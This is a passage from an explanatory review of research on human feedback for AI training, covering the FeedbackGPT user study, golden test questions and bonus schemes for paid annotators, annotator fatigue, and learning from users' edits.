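| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Start a new chat or do the work themselves |
| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Skim the answer, or use it unchecked |
| Communication | Apologises and repeats itself without asking what they mean | Give vague instructions such as "Improve the flow" |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out, or changes more than they asked for | Ask again without adding anything |

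These responses make sense for someone with a deadline. A user who has to write three paragraphs to get one fixed would do better to fix it by hand. Some of the less experienced users simply didn't know they could give feedback.

To lower these barriers, the researchers built FeedbackGPT, a chat window with extra tools. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a change, compare two versions side by side or ask for an explanation. They could also open a side panel with model-generated questions to help them turn a vague complaint into a specific request. Twenty people used both FeedbackGPT and ordinary ChatGPT for a writing task, spending at least 20 minutes with each tool.

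| Property of the feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the goal | 32.5% of messages | 58.4% |
| Says what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Clearly expressed | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length, as a measure of continuing feedback | 242 characters | 585 characters |

All the differences except the one in clarity were statistically significant. The first two improvements probably came mainly from letting people point at a sentence instead of describing where the problem is. Length is a poor measure of whether feedback continues over time, because someone who writes one long message and leaves would score well. The system also attached the highlighted passages to people's messages, so if the count included them, some of the extra length was quotation.

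On average, people agreed that FeedbackGPT made it easier to give feedback and guide the model, and some said in interviews that they felt more in control. But they rated both the resulting text and their own productivity almost the same with the two systems (the text scored 3.87 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 3.91 with FeedbackGPT). Some found the new tools more mentally demanding, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. Developers might also benefit, because comments on what to change in a specific sentence are more useful for training than a thumbs-down, but Sharma and colleagues didn't train a model on the feedback. They also recruited volunteers and set a minimum time, so people in a hurry might ignore the new tools.

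### Test questions and bonuses

The standard defence against careless annotation is to mix in questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* with 90 paid annotators. Each annotator chose the safer of two chatbot answers for nine prompts, two of which were test questions. For half of the annotators, the test questions contained an obvious instruction, such as to select the second response. For the other half, the test questions looked like the rest and were selected because a reward model predicted the answer with near certainty.

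| Type of test question | Accuracy on other questions, passed | Accuracy on other questions, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless people somewhat better, but the gap was 11 percentage points, which is less than one of the seven other questions. Two test questions are also far too few. Someone who reads only half of the questions and guesses the rest is right 75% of the time on clear cases, so they would get two test questions right 56% of the time, but all ten right only 6% of the time if there were ten. The researchers recommend a few tens of test questions, or as many as a hundred.

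Targeted feedback makes it harder to check people's care with test questions. A good test question has an obvious answer, but active learning picks cases without one, so the test question stands out. A correct answer to it is also weak evidence that someone judged the harder cases carefully. An expert panel could agree in advance on the answers to some hard cases, which could then serve as test questions, but that costs more.

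Test questions also don't catch contractors who secretly use chatbots. If one AI is almost certain of the answer, another will probably get it right, so a contractor who copies from a chatbot would pass easily.

Everyone in the experiment could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by passing the test questions, so there was no comparison group to show whether the bonus made people more careful. The results do show that test questions can detect carelessness.

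The case for bonuses is theoretical so far. If people know that they need a certain score for a bonus, they will save effort by aiming just above it, and more checking tempts them to cut the margin finer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how much an employer loses compared with an ideal world in which it could see everyone's effort. With n checked answers, the loss shrinks in proportion to

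1 / √(n log n) for a pass-or-fail bonus

1 / n for pay that rises steadily with the score

Increasing the number of checks from 25 to 100 would therefore cut the loss to about 42% of its earlier value with a pass-or-fail bonus, and to 25% with pay that rises steadily with the score. This favours paying by the score, as long as annotators respond to money as they do in the model.

Preferences often have no correct answer to test against, so Liu, Wang and colleagues also propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves. In their model, a person either judges an item carefully or flips a coin. If careful judgments never change, someone who is careful a fraction c of the time gives the same answer to a repeated question with probability (1 + c²)/2. That is 82% for c = 0.8 and 62.5% for c = 0.5. The check needs no expert, but a person who always prefers the longer answer would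 pass it, and so would someone using a chatbot that always gives the same answer to the same question.

### Shorter sessions and better timing

Shorter sessions might reduce fatigue, but none of these studies tried them. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having everyone label a batch within the same short window and watching for long runs of one label. They expect this to raise agreement without costing more. It might, but if the high agreement came from students conferring, a shared window would encourage more conferring. A fair trial would assign people at random to short or long sessions and compare their accuracy on hidden test questions.

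Another idea is to give each question to whoever is freshest. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested a system that ranks annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. It reduced labelling errors, with a smaller benefit for the trained model. However, the annotators were simulated, and the simulation made them 2% or 4% less accurate when tired, depending on the version, so avoiding tired annotators was almost certain to help. The experiment doesn't show how much fatigue affects real people, or whether an employer could measure it without intrusive monitoring.

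Asking for help less often has better support, since real operators took part in the UniIntervene tests and had to take over much less. The tests can't show whether the remaining corrections were more careful. To find out, researchers could grade corrections from early and late in a session, as Teegavarapu and colleagues did for takeovers in general.

### Showing people what their feedback does

People may try harder if they can see that their feedback has an effect. The best-known early experiment on this is *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013). In it, 51 people used a system called TAMER to train a program by rewarding or punishing its actions while it played a game. Some saw a display of how well the program was performing, and others saw how uncertain it was about its actions.

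Both displays led people to train the program for longer and give more feedback, but only the performance display produced a better program. The researchers concluded that people concentrate on whatever the display measures. This complicates the idea of showing people where a model is uncertain. A model's uncertainty may indicate which cases would be most informative, but a person who sees it on a meter may just try to bring the meter down.

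Chatbot users rarely see any result from their feedback beyond the next reply. Sharma and colleagues recommend showing users how developers use their feedback, but didn't test this. Paid annotators might similarly get a weekly list of errors that the model no longer makes because of their labels. Developers would have to avoid overstating each annotator's effect, since one person's labels seldom change a large model visibly.

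### Learning from edits people make anyway

Feedback takes no extra effort when it comes from work people would do anyway. Several people in Sharma and colleagues' interviews said they often accepted a mediocre answer and fixed it by hand. The edited text is a correction, and a developer could also use it as a preference label. The edits also show where the problem was, which people find hard to describe.

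Sharma and colleagues describe existing work that extracts this kind of signal from chat records, for example by separating follow-up messages that revise an answer from those that start a new task. They suggest that highlighted passages and before-and-after versions from a system like FeedbackGPT could also be used for training, but they did not train a model on any of their participants' edits or comments.

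Edits are also hard to interpret. Someone may change a sentence because it is false, because they dislike the style or because their plans have changed. Unchanged passages are a bigger problem, because users may not have checked them. One participant admitted to copying answers without thinking about feedback when short of time, and another checked only the overall structure. Training that treated every unchanged sentence as approved would reinforce the model's convincing mistakes. Developers would need to pay a sample of users to check some of the sentences they had left unchanged.
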